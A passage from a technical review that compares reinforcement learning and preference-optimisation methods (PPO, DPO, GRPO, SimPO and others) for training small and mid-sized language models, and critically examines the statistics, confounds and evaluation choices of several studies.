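| PPO, semantic similarity | 61.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 34.6 |
| PPO, judge's score | 60.6 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 65.2 | 36.0 |
| PPO, teacher confidence | 63.7 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

No method improved grammar. BLiMP scores stayed within about one point of the starting value, and every Zorro score fell slightly. On entity tracking, three of the four PPO models did better than both DPO models, while the word-overlap model's score fell by nearly half. The entity-tracking test is unreliable, though, because the score had already swung between 20% and 40% during pretraining.

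If the dialogue test used all 8,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of a score near 64% is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 8,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, is about 0.8 points. The 4.1-point gain from DPO on real replies is far too large to come from the choice of test items. The 0.6-point gain from synthetic replies and the 0.6-point loss with the teacher-confidence reward are both compatible with no change. The other three PPO models lost between 2.3 and 3.7 points, which is more than this kind of error explains.

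The calculation leaves out differences between training runs. Training again with another random seed might give a somewhat different model, and the published results contain only one model for each setting. The semantic-similarity model also lost 3.2 points on the pairs matched by words but only 0.2 on those matched by tokens, so part of the apparent damage from PPO depends on how the test pairs were matched.

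### How much of the gap comes from the training data?

DPO training used pairs of real and random replies, the same form as the test pairs. PPO training included no information about which replies real children had given, because the rewards came entirely from larger language models or from comparisons with what those models wrote.

The synthetic DPO run is the fairer comparison with PPO, since both relied on the Llama teacher to determine what counts as a good reply. Replacing the real replies with the teacher's cut DPO's gain from 4.1 points to 0.6. The synthetic DPO model still scored 1.2 points above the best PPO model on the word-matched pairs, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance. Most of DPO's lead in this experiment therefore depended on access to real replies.

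The synthetic pairs may also understate what DPO can do with a teacher. In each pair, a machine wrote the better reply and a child said the worse one, and the two were not matched for length. A model can separate such pairs by style without learning whether a reply fits the question, which is useless on a test where both replies come from children. The training curves are consistent with this explanation. The implicit rewards of better and worse replies moved apart more sharply on synthetic data than on real data, while the test score hardly rose.

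PPO had a different problem with the same teacher, because the word-overlap and similarity rewards compared the model's reply with only one answer to a question that might have dozens of good ones. When a caregiver in CHILDES asked "what is it?", a real child answered "a baby caterpillar!", while the teacher answered "i don't know". The child's answer would have scored close to zero under the word-overlap reward. Padovani and colleagues suggested that an unsuitable reference answer may have steered the model in the wrong direction. They had tried averaging over ten teacher replies, but the resulting reward was too noisy.

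Another possible flaw in the teacher-confidence reward is that it ranks replies by their total log-probability, which favours short ones. Before training, the model's replies already outranked about six of the teacher's ten. After training they outranked about eight, but the model's dialogue score did not improve.

Three of the PPO runs drew on 220,000 caregiver utterances and the fourth on 150,000, compared with 18,000 pairs for DPO, so PPO did not lack training data. The number of updates varied more between the PPO runs. By the time of evaluation, the word-overlap and similarity models had gone through 13,750 steps, the teacher-confidence model through 8,645 and the judge's-score model through 5,000, compared with about 11,250 for DPO (18,000 pairs, ten passes, batches of 16).

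The quality of the PPO training is more doubtful. The researchers used a standard software library's default settings for three of the four rewards and did not search extensively for better settings for either method. Some runs crashed or their reward dropped abruptly. With the judge's score as reward, the average reward rose by only about half a point on the five-point scale, began to decline around step 3,000 and then fell sharply, so they evaluated the model from step 5,000. That model had the lowest score on the word-matched pairs. The teacher-confidence run, the only one with its own learning rate and KL settings, had the highest PPO score on those pairs. One example isn't enough to establish that tuning made the difference, but better settings might have prevented much of the damage.

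This experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn a distinction from 18,000 examples of it, but much weaker evidence that small models are unsuited to PPO, because no PPO run had the same information.

### PPO with a teacher's ratings improved stories

Mayer Martins and colleagues used PPO on a model of similar size and won the interaction track. Their student had the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and learnt from the BabyLM text. It then wrote stories that all began with the same opening about a faraway land. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rated each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was

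( total rating / 9 + 0.4 · length / 100 ) / 1.4

with length in tokens, up to a maximum of 100, and with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

To find out how much pretraining PPO needs, the researchers started it from six checkpoints trained on between 20 million and 900 million words, counting repeats. After PPO, the model pretrained on 90 million words averaged a total rating of 2.3 out of 9, higher than the 500-million-word model before PPO. They conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pretraining.

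The 1 million words include only what the student received. That is about three words for each of the 331,200 stories, and each story got three ratings. The student also generated about 20 million words. The PPO stage used less input text but more computation, taking 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than 10 processor hours for the longest pretraining run.

The same teacher model scored the students' stories in training and testing, and neither human readers nor an independent benchmark confirmed that the stories had improved. The students were also trained on the same opening used to test them. The finding therefore shows that PPO can make a model of this size better at what its teacher rewards, whereas most of the PPO runs on dialogue produced little improvement of this kind. It doesn't show that PPO is better than preference optimisation, because no student was trained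 on pairs of better and worse stories.

The formula also rewards length, so a story of 100 tokens with zero for every rating still gets a reward of 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29, more than a quarter of the maximum. The model pretrained on only 20 million words learnt to write long stories that the teacher still rated close to zero. Mayer Martins and colleagues infer that a model needs between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining to benefit from PPO, presumably because a weaker one writes too few good passages for PPO to reinforce. The models pretrained on 90 and 200 million words gained most. The 900-million-word model gained less but ended with the highest ratings and the shortest stories.

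It is unclear whether the dialogue model falls above or below that threshold. Its training text contained only 10 million words, but the model was trained on that text ten times, and the storytelling study's word counts include repeats. The threshold may also be lower for dialogue, because replying to a caregiver in a few words is easier than telling a coherent story.

The 900-million-word model's scores on the standard tests changed little. Its entity-tracking score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, perhaps from practice in keeping track of characters, and its average on a set of language-understanding tasks fell by 0.7 points.

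### Rewards based on how caregivers react

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) later used PPO with rewards based on the behaviour of real caregivers. Their GPT-2-type model was even smaller, with two layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 9 million parameters. They pretrained it on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregiver speech.

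They then trained several reward models on CHILDES. Each took a child's utterance as input and predicted one aspect of the caregiver's next response, such as whether it was warm or whether it reused the child's sentence structure. In the PPO stage, the small model produced utterances and one of the reward models scored them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each reward changed the estimated chance that a generated utterance was grammatical.

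| The reward favours utterances after which the caregiver is likely to | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Refrain from asking for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledge the utterance ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Respond warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stay close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

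The algorithm and the starting models were the same throughout, but the effect ranged from clearly helpful to clearly harmful. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first reward indirectly favours good grammar because adults are more likely to reuse a child's sentence structure when it is correct. They also suggest that a reward for closeness in meaning can favour faulty sentences, because adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form, which barely changes the meaning.

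These estimates are more reliable than those for the dialogue model because they combine three pretraining seeds with three PPO seeds and three rounds of generation. But they come from an automatic grammar classifier, and a model can score well on such a classifier by producing simple sentences. The model trained to avoid requests for clarification produced sentences such as "i don't know" and "can you see it?". The statistical analysis did account for utterance length.

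None of the five rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro, although two made the text the models generated more grammatical. Padovani and colleagues describe a similar outcome in earlier work by Stöpler and colleagues, in which a speaker model summarised a passage and earned a reward if a listener model could answer a question from the summary. The speaker's behaviour changed, but its scores on language benchmarks did not improve.

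PPO directly changes the probability of sentences the model tends to write. Minimal-pair tests often contain sentences the model would hardly ever write, so improvements in its writing may not show up there. The dialogue test is also a minimal-pair test, and what it measures is close to what DPO trains. Scoring the replies that each of the six models wrote would have been fairer to PPO, but Padovani and colleagues report only an informal look at their model's writing.

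PPO can still improve scores on minimal pairs if the reward contains the right information. As an upper bound, Liu and colleagues trained another reward model directly on the labelled sentences from BLiMP and Zorro. PPO with this reward improved both the test scores and the grammar of the generated utterances. Because the reward model had seen the test sentences, the gain does not show how well the language model would do on unfamiliar ones, but it does show that a tiny network trained with PPO can improve on such tests. DPO had a similar but smaller advantage in the dialogue experiment, because it trained on pairs of the same kind as the test but not on the test itself.

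### Corrections as preference pairs

Preference methods also have difficulties at this size. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on 100 million words and tried to make it a better conversation partner. The model continued telephone conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher wrote an improved version of each reply. Each preference pair used the teacher's version as the preferred answer and the model's own reply as the rejected one.

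The researchers compared ORPO with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that, like ORPO, needs no reference model. Both methods ran for five rounds, with a new part of the data in each round. The researchers scored dialogue quality by averaging several automatic measures of vocabulary and cohesion. The average rose from 0.425 for the base model to 0.459 with ORPO and 0.496 with CPO. A second pair of models, built to read longer stretches of text, scored only 0.346 and 0.389 after the same training.

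CPO also appears to have raised the BLiMP score from 70.5% to 75.7%, but the difference may come from pretraining because the comparison may use the wrong base model. That model's scores closely resemble those of two other preference-trained models with a medium text length, whose BLiMP score was 71.4%. The human evaluation covered only ten dialogues of eight turns. The judges found the better models' replies grammatical and cohesive, but rated them as failing on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.

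In preliminary trials, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words repeated themselves or wrote incoherent replies during preference optimisation, and their improvements were inconsistent. The storytelling study found that PPO needs a minimum amount of pretraining, and these trials suggest that preference optimisation can need one too. Even when every pair includes a good answer, a model may be too weak to learn much from it. Salhan and colleagues did not try PPO, so their work can't show which method works better with a weak model.

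The closest thing to a comparison on equal terms comes from the challenge's results. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' SimPO baseline, which used the same GPT-2 small architecture, training texts and Llama teacher as the storytelling model. In each of 20 rounds, the student wrote continuations of some passages and the teacher corrected them for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected text for seven passes with ordinary next-token prediction and two with SimPO.

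The storytelling model trained with PPO averaged 37.6 over all the challenge's tests, and the SimPO baseline averaged 37.3. This gap is too small to favour either method, and the comparison was not controlled, because the models also differed in their training task and in the feedback they received from the teacher. The findings contain no score for the PPO baseline that the organisers had planned.

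Neither model did much better than one trained only on text. A plain GPT-2 small scored 36.2, and the best of the organisers' text-only baselines, which combined two ways of predicting missing words, scored 43.5. The best variant of the dialogue model in the published ranking scored 28.5. This variant was trained with PPO on the judge's ratings, and it ranked highest despite its poor result on the dialogue test. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that learning through interaction is not yet as effective as pretraining on natural text. At this size, the choice of pretraining method affected the overall score far more than the choice between PPO and SimPO.

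### How much does DPO add to supervised fine-tuning?

A gain from DPO may come from the contrast between better and worse answers, or just from more training on good ones. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with a model trained only with SFT. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) makes this comparison using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which had far more pretraining than the BabyLM models.

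Feng and Yang's main task was deciding whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They turned each of 283,011 training examples into a preference pair, with the correct label as the better answer and the wrong label as the worse one. On 40,430 further examples, SFT reached an accuracy of 89.87%, DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run, at the checkpoint that did best on those same examples, and they don't treat the differences as statistically significant. By comparison, using a hundred times as much training data had raised SFT's accuracy by ten points.

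The results agree closely because the two losses are similar when there are only two possible labels. In that case, the model's probability for the correct label is σ(Δ), where Δ is the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. The SFT loss is therefore −log σ(Δ). The DPO loss, as printed in the paper, leaves out the reference model and equals −log σ(β · Δ). With β = 0.2, the two losses differ only in how quickly their gradients shrink on an example that the model already gets right. The experiment is a fair test of these two losses, but it provides little evidence about open-ended answers, where raising the probability of a good answer is very different from lowering that of a particular bad one.

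In the other task, which was open-ended, the model read the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and wrote the remaining eleven. A score from 0 to 100 measured how many short character sequences its lines shared with the original. The model scored about 41.9 after SFT. In the preference pairs, Shakespeare's lines were the better answer and the model's own attempt was the worse one.

DPO on 97 pairs from the sonnets already used for SFT added 0.19 points, and DPO on 65 pairs from sonnets that SFT had not used added 0.28. Both gains are within about one standard deviation (0.28) of the scores of samples from the same model. Expanding the 65 pairs to 325 by adding more bad continuations for the same openings brought no improvement. There were too few poems to establish a general limit on DPO in small models, but the result shows that pairing good answers with more bad ones doesn't always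 help.

The dialogue experiment did not include a run with SFT on the 18,000 real replies, so part of DPO's 4.1-point gain could have come from training on more real conversation. That part is probably small, because the fine-tuning data was only about 245,000 tokens and the model had already made ten passes through 10 million words of similar dialogue. The gain more likely came from the contrast between real and random replies, which the test also used.

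## Does the ranking of methods change between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters?

In Li's experiments, GRPO performed about as well as DPO at 0.5 billion parameters and much better at 1.5 billion. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) found GRPO ahead of DPO by similar amounts at 1.5, 7 and 8 billion. Li concludes that rankings reverse as models grow, but this reversal is only between SFT and the preference methods, because Li ran no reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters.

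### One training recipe at four sizes

Li wrote the OXRL software framework, in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for loading models, supplying data and testing. Its offline methods differ only in how they compute the loss. Li used it for about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, training them on problems from GSM8K's training set of 7,473 and testing them on 1,319 others.

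SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions. The preference methods used pairs made from a model's own attempts, and GRPO had the model write four new answers to each problem during training. All methods used the same learning rate (10⁻⁶), three passes over the data and batches of eight problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems answered correctly in the required format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
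|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 0.5 billion parameters, every method except SimPO scored between 32.5% and 34.5%. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of a score near 34% is about 1.3 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.8 points. The order of those five methods could easily be due to chance.

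At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, more than four standard errors. Three GRPO runs with different random seeds scored 57.5%, 57.9% and 58.6%, so the lead doesn't depend on one lucky run. GRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points, just under two standard errors, so that lead is likely real but less certain. Li suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model writes enough correct solutions for training to reinforce them.

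These two columns differ in prompt as well as model size. Li tested the 0.5-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt, and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models with eight. Worked examples show a model both how to reason and how to lay out its answer, so they may help some trained models more than others.

The result also depends on the version of GRPO. The scores in the table are for SGRPO, which computes its loss token by token. GSPO, whose loss treats the whole answer as a unit, scored 19.9% at 0.5 billion parameters and 39.6% at 1.5 billion, though the second figure comes from a model saved after one of the three passes. A third version, CISPO, broke down and scored 0.2% and 5.2%. If Li had tested only GSPO, DPO would have beaten reinforcement learning at both sizes.

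GRPO used much more computation than DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, one GRPO run took about 84 minutes on two H100 processors, or 2.8 processor hours, while DPO took 20 minutes on one. At 0.5 billion, GRPO took 6.1 hours and DPO took 0.07. Li's budget doesn't list the computation used to generate the preference pairs, so DPO's true total was somewhat higher. Still, no DPO run used a similar amount of computation on fresh pairs, so the 8.9-point gap is between two training procedures with unequal budgets.

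### How much of the reversal comes from answer format?

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO moved from last place to first, and SFT moved from first place among the offline methods to last. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking. But the scores in the table use strict marking, which accepts a correct answer only in the expected format. Li also marked the answers flexibly, by looking for the number in the text. Of the flexible scores below, those at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters come from Li's first set of runs.

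| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.3 | not run | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | not run | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

Under flexible marking, DPO is the best method at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five. SFT still drops from first to last. It leads DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion and trails it by 4.7 at 7 billion, a deficit of about three standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that SFT does worse relative to DPO in the larger model, but SimPO's first place depends on the marking method.

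At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible score, which Li takes as evidence of exceptionally well-formatted answers. Good formatting alone can't produce this gap, because a correct answer in the right format should normally count under both kinds of marking. Flexible marking usually takes the last number in the text, so the SimPO model may have given a correct answer and then kept writing and included another number, which would be a flaw.

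Format has an even larger effect on the 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, it got 62.9% of the problems right under flexible marking but only 10.7% under strict marking, which is why it appears worse at mathematics than the 0.5-billion-parameter model. SFT and DPO then raised its strict score but lowered its flexible score by about 20 points. The model probably did not get better at mathematics, since it gave the right number less often, although Li counts the strict gains as improvements.

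Li doesn't specify the prompt used to test the 3-billion-parameter models. If it included no worked examples, that could explain much of their trouble with format. It would also affect Li's estimate of how much model size improves the score. Under strict marking, the 7-billion-parameter DPO model scores 67.9 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter one, which Li trained in the same way. Under flexible marking, the nearest available comparison gives a difference of about 42 points.

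### LoRA, training data and random seeds

Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models differently. Li trained every parameter of the smaller models, but this was not feasible at 7 billion on the available hardware, so Li used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million numbers, a correction of rank 16 requires 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 trainable numbers.

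LoRA restricts the weight updates, which might help some losses and hinder others, so Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with and without it. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li concludes that model size, not LoRA, caused the reversal.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because nobody ran the remaining combination, full training at 7 billion parameters, and LoRA may have a different effect in a model that already solves three quarters of the problems. The scores at 3 billion also mostly reflect answer format. SimPO got exactly 91 problems right with both full training and LoRA, and the first full SFT run got exactly as many right as the LoRA run. These matches are surprising if the two kinds of training produced different models, and Li doesn't comment on them.

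The learning rate is another weak point, because Li used the same one for LoRA as for full training. LoRA trains far fewer parameters and often needs a higher rate. Xiong and colleagues, for example, used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full training and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. SFT improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points under strict marking, and a higher rate might have changed that result.

The training times also don't fit well with the claim that the training recipes were identical. A LoRA run took 12 or 13 minutes at 3 billion parameters and between 335 and 362 minutes at 7 billion, on the same kind of processor. A model with about 2.3 times as many parameters should not need more than 25 times as long. The published settings are the same for both, so the difference may be technical, but it is also possible that the larger models received more training.

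The training data may explain SFT's fall more simply than model size or LoRA does. Every model trains on the same reference solutions, but stronger models write better attempts of their own. A reference solution is often much better than anything a weak model writes. A 7-billion-parameter model that already gets 76% of the problems right has less to learn from the same text, and may learn more from pairs of its own correct and incorrect attempts. Li would have had to train SFT on the preferred answers from the pairs to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

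After the first experiments, Li discovered that the data-loading code had ignored the random seed. Repeated offline runs had used the data in the same order and ended with the same scores, so they could not be used to measure chance variation. Li fixed the code and retrained five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but some scores changed considerably. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

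Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the fault, so each score at that size in effect comes from a single run. SimPO leads DPO there by 2.0 points, which is less than several of the changes that a new seed caused in smaller models. The study is also a single-author preprint, but Li has released the code, settings and outputs, so others can check the results.

### Do any of twenty DPO variants beat DPO?

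SimPO's poor results in the small models may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of γ = 0.5, so to reach the target, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A typical token of the chosen answer must therefore be about 148 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected answer. With β = 2, as in the earlier worked example, a difference of 0.25 would be enough.

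No realistic pair of mathematics solutions meets the first requirement, so training keeps acting on every pair. The weight on a pair is 0.62 when the two averages are equal and still 0.60 when they differ by one unit per token. DPO's loss, by contrast, puts less weight on a pair once the policy separates it well. Li used the same settings at 7 billion parameters, so the settings alone don't explain why SimPO did better there. But SimPO's last place at 0.5 and 1.5 billion is poor evidence about what it can do in a small model.

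Different sizes may also need different settings. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO with another preference objective in models with 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tunes the settings separately at each size. Li kept one learning rate and one β throughout. A method can therefore change rank between two of Li's models because the fixed settings suit one model better than the other.

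In another part of the study, Li trained DPO and 19 of its variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, which was 4.1 points above DPO. DPOP and IPO were 3.9 and 2.6 points above DPO, and SimPO came last, 11.5 points below it. To limit chance findings, Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 19. Only SimPO's difference from DPO was significant at the resulting threshold of 0.0026, and Li concludes that none of the variants improves on DPO.

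The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but DPO's scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, and most variants had one of between 1.5 and 3. If the standard deviation is 2, the standard error of the difference between two averages of five runs is

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.3 points

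With so few runs, an observed difference must be at least about 2.9 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. The true difference must be about 4 to 4.5 points for the experiment to detect it 80% of the time, or about 7 or 8 points with Li's stricter threshold. Even at the 0.05 level, the experiment would detect a true difference of 1 point only about one time in ten.

An improvement of 4 points could therefore exist and still fail Li's test, as ORPO's did. The test rules out only very large improvements. IPO also scored 3.2 points above DPO in the main comparison at this size, which makes a modest real advantage plausible. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by only about 1 point. That is close to the 1.2-point spread between DPO, IPO and KTO before the seed fault was fixed, but the spread after the fix was 3.2 points.

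Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods in this experiment ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, apparently because of the same fault. Yet the test scores of all 20 varied between seeds. Identical runs should have produced identical scores, because the models answered without random sampling. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the measured spread may not reliably show how much the methods vary.

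### The differences nearly vanish on other tests

The best and worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. Li also tested the same models on MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems, where the gap was only 0.54 points. SFT scored 27.0%, SimPO 26.7%, KTO and GRPO 26.6%, and DPO 26.5%. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to establish a ranking on MATH. They therefore don't support Li's description of the result as another change in the ranking, with SimPO rising to second place and GRPO falling to fourth.

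Three general tests of science questions and everyday reasoning gave a similar result. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. At 7 billion, they averaged between 68.4% and 69.1%, compared with 68.9%.

Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, particularly when a test rewards a certain format. GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is thus evidence that it fitted the model better to GSM8K, but not that it produced better mathematical reasoning in general. A longer training run on more varied problems might produce a gap between the methods on MATH too, and the next comparison trained models this way.

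### GRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters

Xiong and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO in three models that had first gone through the same SFT on about 80,000 long solutions derived from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. About 10,000 more problems were available for DPO and GRPO. The tests covered competition mathematics (MATH500 and AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and logical reasoning (BoardGameQA).

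They also tried Step-DPO, which applies the DPO loss to single steps of a solution. Ordinary DPO compares two complete solutions, so a solution with nine good steps and one mistake is labelled worse as a whole. Step-DPO compares two possible next steps after the same beginning. The researchers label these steps by estimating how likely the model is to reach a correct final answer from each one. The table gives the average score over the four tests, in percent.

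| Starting model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | GRPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 8.4 |

GRPO beat DPO on all four tests with all three models. GRPO's lead was almost the same at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but it should be clearly smaller at 1.5 billion if small size held reinforcement learning back. The lead was somewhat larger at 8 billion, but that model comes from another family with different pretraining. About half the average lead at 1.5 billion comes from AIME, a set of only 30 problems, so a difference of 2 points between leads is too small to interpret.

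Step-DPO came within about 1 point of GRPO at every size. A preference loss can therefore roughly match reinforcement learning in a model of 1.5 billion parameters if its labels contain enough detail. DPO's weakness in this experiment came at least partly from the coarse information in its pairs. The researchers' Step-DPO procedure also includes exploration, because the current policy generates new candidate steps in each round. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that exploration.

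Xiong and colleagues gave the methods they trained the same problems, but Step-DPO received more feedback on each problem than ordinary DPO. According to the settings in the main text, Step-DPO examines four steps per problem, with two candidates for each step and eight trial continuations from each candidate. That makes 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 extra continuations per problem, each with a check of the final answer. Ordinary DPO receives only the label on each pair. The three methods were also baselines for the researchers' own method, which adds a planning component and scored higher than all of them, so the researchers had less reason to tune DPO and GRPO thoroughly.

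Preparation for reinforcement learning mattered a great deal in these models. Xiong and colleagues quote published results for SimpleRL, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. SimpleRL's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 23.0% on MATH500, while the same base model scored 86.5% after SFT and GRPO. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82.1% after SFT and GRPO, far above the SimpleRL model five times its size. The projects used different data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to SFT.

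### Seventeen algorithms at 2 billion parameters

Li tried only one set of hyperparameters per method, so tuning might change the order. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned far more extensively, with over 3,500 runs of 17 algorithms. They tried three values for each of three hyperparameters per algorithm, including the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers.

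A larger Gemma model with 7 billion parameters then compared each trained model's answers to 200 prompts with the SFT model's answers. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE with a baseline is the basic advantage-weighted update, without PPO's clipping. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two of these win rates is nearly 5 points, so the data don't show a clear difference between GRPO, REINFORCE and DPO. PPO trails GRPO by 17 points on summaries, which is much harder to explain by chance.

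At this size, the gap between the two reinforcement learning algorithms was larger than the gap between the better one and DPO. Someone who compared DPO only with PPO would have concluded that preference optimisation suits small models better than reinforcement learning does. The experiments with 135-million-parameter models on dialogue data compared only those two algorithms.

In this benchmark, Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences while the model trained instead of using the usual offline DPO, so DPO learnt from fresh answers just as GRPO did. The near-tie between the two methods is compatible with the idea that fresh answers matter more than the loss, but can't establish it without an offline DPO run.

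The 7-billion-parameter judge was also unreliable, and the researchers estimate that it was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% win rate may be due to chance, or the judge may be consistently biased towards something other than quality. Some models with high rewards had collapsed into repeating the same fragment of a word.

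Spangher and colleagues suggest that training with a reward model becomes harder when both the policy and the reward model are small. They trained policies of only one size, so their experiments can't test this.

### Smaller comparisons and a test with dialogue games

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours DPO over GRPO for training a language model to write plans that another system carries out. DPO raised the success rate to 0.21, compared with 0.18 for GRPO, and left 166 instructions unsolved instead of 175. The paper attributes the difference to rewards that varied greatly in size between instructions, when training the planner only required knowing which of two plans was better. The difference is small, but the explanation concerns the task, so it would apply to a model of any size.

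*StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to specialise a language model in statistics, turned to DPO after unsatisfactory results with GRPO. Its best model applied DPO to a later version of the SFT model than the one trained with GRPO, so the improvement may come as much from the better starting point as from DPO.

The ranking can also depend on whether a test resembles the training data. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on seven conversational games. In one, a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, and another player has to guess it. The paper tested the models on new rounds of these games and on eight games not used in training.

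The score is the share of games that a model completes without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play. Before training, the model completed 58.5% of the familiar games with an average quality of 33.2 out of 100, so its score was 0.585 × 33.2 = 19.4. The last column of the table gives the average score on two benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Familiar games | New games | General tests |
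|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

DPO is well ahead of GRPO on familiar games but well behind it on new ones, so the ranking depends on which games are used for testing. The dialogue experiment with the 135-million-parameter model resembles the test on familiar games, because DPO's training pairs had the same form as the test pairs.

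The methods trained on very different data in this experiment too. SFT used about 7,000 successful games played by many other models, and DPO used pairs of successful and unsuccessful moves or dialogues from the same collection. GRPO used only the model's own games, with eight attempts at each and the game's score as the reward. The model evidently learned the familiar games quickly from other models' demonstrations, but training on them damaged its general abilities. GRPO avoided that damage, but when it followed SFT, it undid most of what SFT had taught about the familiar games.

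DPO was applied only to models that had already gone through SFT, so its results include SFT's losses on new games and general tests. Horst and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement made these losses worse. DPO's training data also had no preference pairs from one of the seven familiar games, which may have lowered its score on those games.

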